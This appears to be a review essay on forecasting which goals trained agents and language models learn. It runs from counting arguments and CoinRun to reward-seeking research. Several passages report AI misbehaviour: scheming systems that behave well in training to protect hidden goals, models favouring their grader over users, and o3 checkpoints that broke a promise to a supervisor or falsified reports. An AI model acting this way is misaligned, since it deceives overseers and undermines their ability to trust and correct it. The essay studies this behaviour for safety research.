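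The change reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them, so "fixed" is too strong. The result is still good evidence against the idea that training picks at random from everything that fits the data. It is weaker evidence that people can predict the goal, because the experimenters had already seen the agent move right, which told them what to vary. In the cheese maze, a similar remedy worked less well than they expected.

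Another commenter replied that even after weighting the possibilities by any reasonable estimate of what networks tend to learn, the unwanted ones vastly outnumber the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why the same argument did not also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, or assistants that were trained to follow instructions in English and also follow them in other languages. Neither offered a calculation. The reviewer's examples show that networks often generalize as people want. But developers also test their systems and add data when something goes wrong, so a product that works after several rounds of this is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the outcome of the first.

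The reviewer had at first given the essay a "very grudging +9" for importance, but lowered it to +1 after a reply by Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argued, for much the same reason as Hubinger, that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. He also questioned whether CoinRun was relevant to the AI systems that worry pessimists. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal could see that behaving well in training would serve that goal, so good behaviour in training would rule out almost no goals. The CoinRun agents could not reason this way, and Byrnes wasn't sure that it was a good way to think about the best current language models either. He would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming were ruled out for other reasons.

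His reply limits what either side can conclude from the experiments. An agent that cannot reason about its own training can reveal its goal only through its behavior, so an extra training level can penalize a wrong goal. But adding such levels might have no effect on a system that behaves well in order to protect its goal.

### What each side would have to show

When the training data fit two goals equally well, the network and the training method can still lead to the same goal almost every time, so underspecification doesn't imply a random outcome. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour-and-shape agents, the random seed mattered more on black backgrounds than on textured ones, so the effect of chance has to be measured in each case.

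An outcome also wasn't necessarily foreseeable just because it makes sense afterwards. If the CoinRun agent had learned to go for the coin instead of moving right, an observer could have explained that just as easily, since the coin is a distinctive object that the agent always touches just before it receives a reward. The claim that training favours the simpler goal is a forecast only if someone has specified beforehand how to measure simplicity. Belrose and Pope make this complaint about arguments that schemers are simpler than other systems, noting that on one common definition "simpler" just means "more likely". The same complaint applies to explaining the CoinRun result by calling the proxy simple.

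To show that goals are unpredictable, pessimists would need evidence that people who know the training levels, the reward, the network and the algorithm still cannot forecast the goal better than a crude guess. The claim that the goal will probably be unintended is separate, and could be true even if goals were perfectly predictable. To support it, researchers would need to fix in advance a way of weighting possible goals that correctly predicts the many cases in which networks generalize as intended, and that still gives most of the weight to unintended goals in advanced systems. Turner thinks a sound argument about scheming would have to estimate what share of a network's possible parameter settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions.

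Turner also concedes that it is hard to predict how unknown future architectures will generalize on unknown tasks, so refuting the counting argument doesn't provide a forecast of their goals. To show that goals are predictable, those who think so would have to name an agent's goal before testing it, use environments that nobody designed around a known proxy, and record their failed predictions as well as their successful ones. In some of those environments, the intended goal should be harder to learn than its proxies. Otherwise, a method that always predicted the intended goal would look more accurate than it is. Carlsmith asked for something similar in his reply to Belrose and Pope. If some property of training explains why networks don't overfit, he wanted to know what it implies about goal misgeneralization in systems that aren't scheming.

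## 2025 and 2026: forecasting goals from training

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to work out how particular features of training affect the goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal, and how the training method selects levels. In their main example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

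Real training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume only that it finds one whose average reward is within a small margin of the best. If distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy that always heads for the corner falls within that margin. Suppose the maximum reward on a level is 1, the margin is 0.02, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. The corner-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so training may settle on it. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss exceeds 0.45.

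The alternative is to select training levels by regret, which is how far a policy's reward on a level falls short of the best possible. An adversary keeps picking the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to minimize that maximum regret. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks those levels even if they would otherwise be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable, its regret in deployment is at most 0.02, provided the adversary could have chosen the levels that occur there.

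In grid-world experiments, training on randomly sampled levels produced goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they sometimes failed too, and the more advanced ones failed less often. To use these methods, designers must be able to generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy and to reward the agent correctly on them, but they don't need to know the proxy in advance.

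The theorems establish which goals training can leave in place but don't model inductive bias. The length of training can also matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then went to the top-left region, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went straight for the cheese. An estimate of the policy's complexity rose in steps as its regret fell, so by this measure the proxy of going to the top-left region was simpler than the intended goal. This measure defines simplicity independently of which goal the agent learned, but the estimates came from the agent during training, so they were not a forecast.

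### What 298 maze agents preferred

Brown and Young tried to forecast agents' goals from their training. They trained 298 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Some agents trained on a single goal object and others on one object and then a second, with 3 million steps per stage. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object with no effect on reward.

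Each agent then ran for 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. One colour and two shapes among these objects had never belonged to a goal.

Learning to reach one object doesn't determine how an agent will choose between two others, so its choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and predicting that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, even in situations that training had not covered.

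Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it could already find the new goal by its colour, so it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

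Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found in 2022. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network. But the 2022 agents also used convolutional networks, so the network type cannot explain the difference by itself. How the objects look on screen probably matters too. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature in Brown and Young's mazes. The colour-versus-shape study of 2023 also traced an apparent colour preference to the image's colour channels. The ranking had exceptions even within Brown and Young's experiment. For example, the agent trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects but only weakly preferred diamonds.

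### Simulating the effect of training

Brown and Young's forecasting method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, or latent variables, one for each colour and one for each shape. It then simulates how training would change those numbers. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape. An agent that can reach objects with values a and b chooses the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

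If a training stage has no distractor and continues until the values settle, the simulation has an exact solution:

w = w₀ + ((1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ

- w₀ is the list of latent variables before the stage, and w is the list after it.
- φ describes the goal object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for every other feature.
- S is the saliency matrix. It determines how readily each feature gains value, and Sw is the resulting list of feature values. Sᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped.
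- φ·Sw₀ is the value of the goal object before the stage, found by adding up the values of its features.
- τ is a constant for how imperfectly agents pursue their training goal. Training stops raising the goal object's value when it reaches 1/τ.
- ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in Sᵀφ. Dividing by it makes the goal object's value end at exactly 1/τ.

Each stage brings the value of its goal object to the same level and divides the change among the object's features, with the more salient features getting a larger share.

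Suppose crosses have a salience of 2, red and diamonds each have a salience of 1, and features don't interact. Let 1/τ be 5 and let every latent variable start at 0. For a red cross, the entries of Sᵀφ are 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 5. The object's value is 5 below its target, so the multiplier is 5/5 = 1 and the latent variables become 2 for cross and 1 for red. Multiplying these by the saliences gives feature values of 4 for cross and 1 for red.

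If the same agent is then trained on a red diamond, the object starts with a value of 1 because it is red, which is 4 short of the target. Dividing this gap by the sum of the squares, 2, gives a multiplier of 2. Red rises from 1 to 3 and diamond from 0 to 2, while cross stays at 4. The table also includes two other training pipelines for comparison.

| Training | Cross | Red | Diamond | Value of a black cross | Value of a blue diamond |
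|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Black and blue never appear in training, so their values stay at 0. After training on the red cross and then the red diamond, the agent would choose a black cross over a blue diamond about 87% of the time, although its most recent goal was a diamond. An agent trained only on the red diamond would choose the blue diamond about 86% of the time. Reversing the training order halves the value of crosses, because red already accounts for half of the target value when training on the red cross begins.

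### How good the forecasts were

The full method fits 57 constants, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect forecast. The method's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. No method that adds up feature values could have an error below 0.125 on these agents. When the researchers fitted the constants on three quarters of the pipelines and forecast the rest, the error rose only to 0.153.

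In a harder test, constants fitted only on agents trained in one stage also helped forecast the outcomes for agents trained in two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that considered only the most recent goal and 0.378 for treating the outcomes as equally likely.

This is much closer to a forecast than the 2022 explanations, but it still depended on watching similar agents first. Brown and Young also designed the method to explain patterns they had already seen in the two-stage agents. They tested only mazes, one network architecture and one training algorithm, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The many similar pipelines partly make up for the single seed, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents show how far two runs of the same pipeline can diverge.

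The researchers also chose the features by hand. Colour and shape are obvious candidates in these mazes, but in CoinRun the method could predict an agent that runs past the coin only if someone had already listed "towards the right" as a feature.

Accounting for training order also improves the forecasts less than the worked example might suggest. A variant that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.1534 on the full data, against 0.1513 for the proposed method. The gap was wider when the researchers forecast two-stage agents from one-stage agents (0.202 against 0.185). Brown and Young found strong order effects only where the two goals shared a feature, and they suspect their method doesn't fully capture these effects.

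### Motivations that score equally well

The relevant features are much harder to list for a language model than for an agent trained in mazes. A capable language model can also learn about the process that scores it and aim for a high score, a candidate goal that has no counterpart in the mazes.

In December 2025, two AI safety researchers proposed the behavioral selection model for reasoning about such cases. In this model, a motivation is a description that helps predict an AI's decisions. A motivation becomes more common in training to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. How common it ends up also depends on a prior, meaning how readily the network would arrive at that motivation in the first place.

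Selection acts only on behaviour, so it can favour several motivations equally. A model that learns to program by passing accurate tests might want to write working code, to pass the tests, or to be deployed so that it can gain influence later. All three motivations could lead it to write the same code. If their prior odds were 6 to 3 to 1, selecting equally for all three would leave those odds unchanged. The forecast therefore depends on the prior, as in the repaired counting argument, and nobody has measured that prior for a large language model.

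Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training as well as possible. It doesn't consider reward-seeking especially likely within that family, and thinks it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise. Developers can make the intended motivation fit training better, for example with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits an exploit so that using it no longer conflicts with the instructions.

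The behavioral selection model originally left out how quickly a motivation can improve, as its authors later recognized. A model that reasons about its reward might at first do no better than others, but it might find high-scoring strategies sooner and apply that skill to new tasks. Two motivations that end up equally fit could therefore have very different chances of reaching that fitness first.

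Other researchers have tried to quantify selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a toy experiment, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait became more common during training if it was positively correlated with quality, even though it contributed nothing to the reward, and less common if it was negatively correlated. A trait absent from all the available actions could not spread. A forecast therefore needs information about both the reward and the behaviour a model already produces when reinforcement learning begins.

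Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down a change in how often a trait occurs into the training pressures that cause it, so researchers can test arguments about those pressures by measurement. It forecasts how common a trait will become, which suits language models better than forecasting a single goal.

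### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

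The researchers further trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One version of the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other version reversed the preferences. If the model writes code in the style the grader supposedly prefers under both versions, it is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents have to state both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users share it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work as well, because a capable model might recognize a test and respond to that.

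To check the method, the researchers first applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations.

They then tested four checkpoints saved at successive points in the training of OpenAI's o3. These came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and were not the released model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

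Højmark and colleagues expected the same trend in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needs the tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between checkpoints. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

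The researchers correctly predicted how a disposition would carry over to a new kind of task, though they had already seen the trend in coding style. The result also matters for the dispute over "good" behaviour in training, because honesty that depends on a belief about the grader could disappear when that belief changes. The method cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

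Reinforcement learning evidently increases reward-seeking much more in some models than in others. In a comparison on one coding-style feature, training that taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Similar training raised it from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. No published forecast specifies which models will show it.

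### Why variety can remove one proxy and favour another

Varying the coin's position weakened the proxy in CoinRun, but more varied training may strengthen reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and hypothesizes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as tasks become more diverse. In the model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research's framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

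Both effects can occur because varied training penalizes a proxy goal only when pursuing it lowers the reward. Moving the coin penalizes an agent that always runs right, but not a competent reward-seeker, which goes wherever the reward is.

Variety also affects how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly across ten environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in about 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in about ten. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes either way, provided that what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others. The CoinRun agents had no way to represent a grader, so variety could only push them towards the coin.

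This reasoning favours general strategies, which include "do what the user wants" as well as reward-seeking. Variety alone doesn't determine which of the two a model learns. Selecting levels by regret wouldn't either, because that method calculates regret from the same reward that a reward-seeker pursues. A competent reward-seeker has no more regret than a model with the intended goal when the reward is correct, and may have less when it is faulty. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run, so their results concern the amount of reinforcement learning and don't test the prediction about variety.
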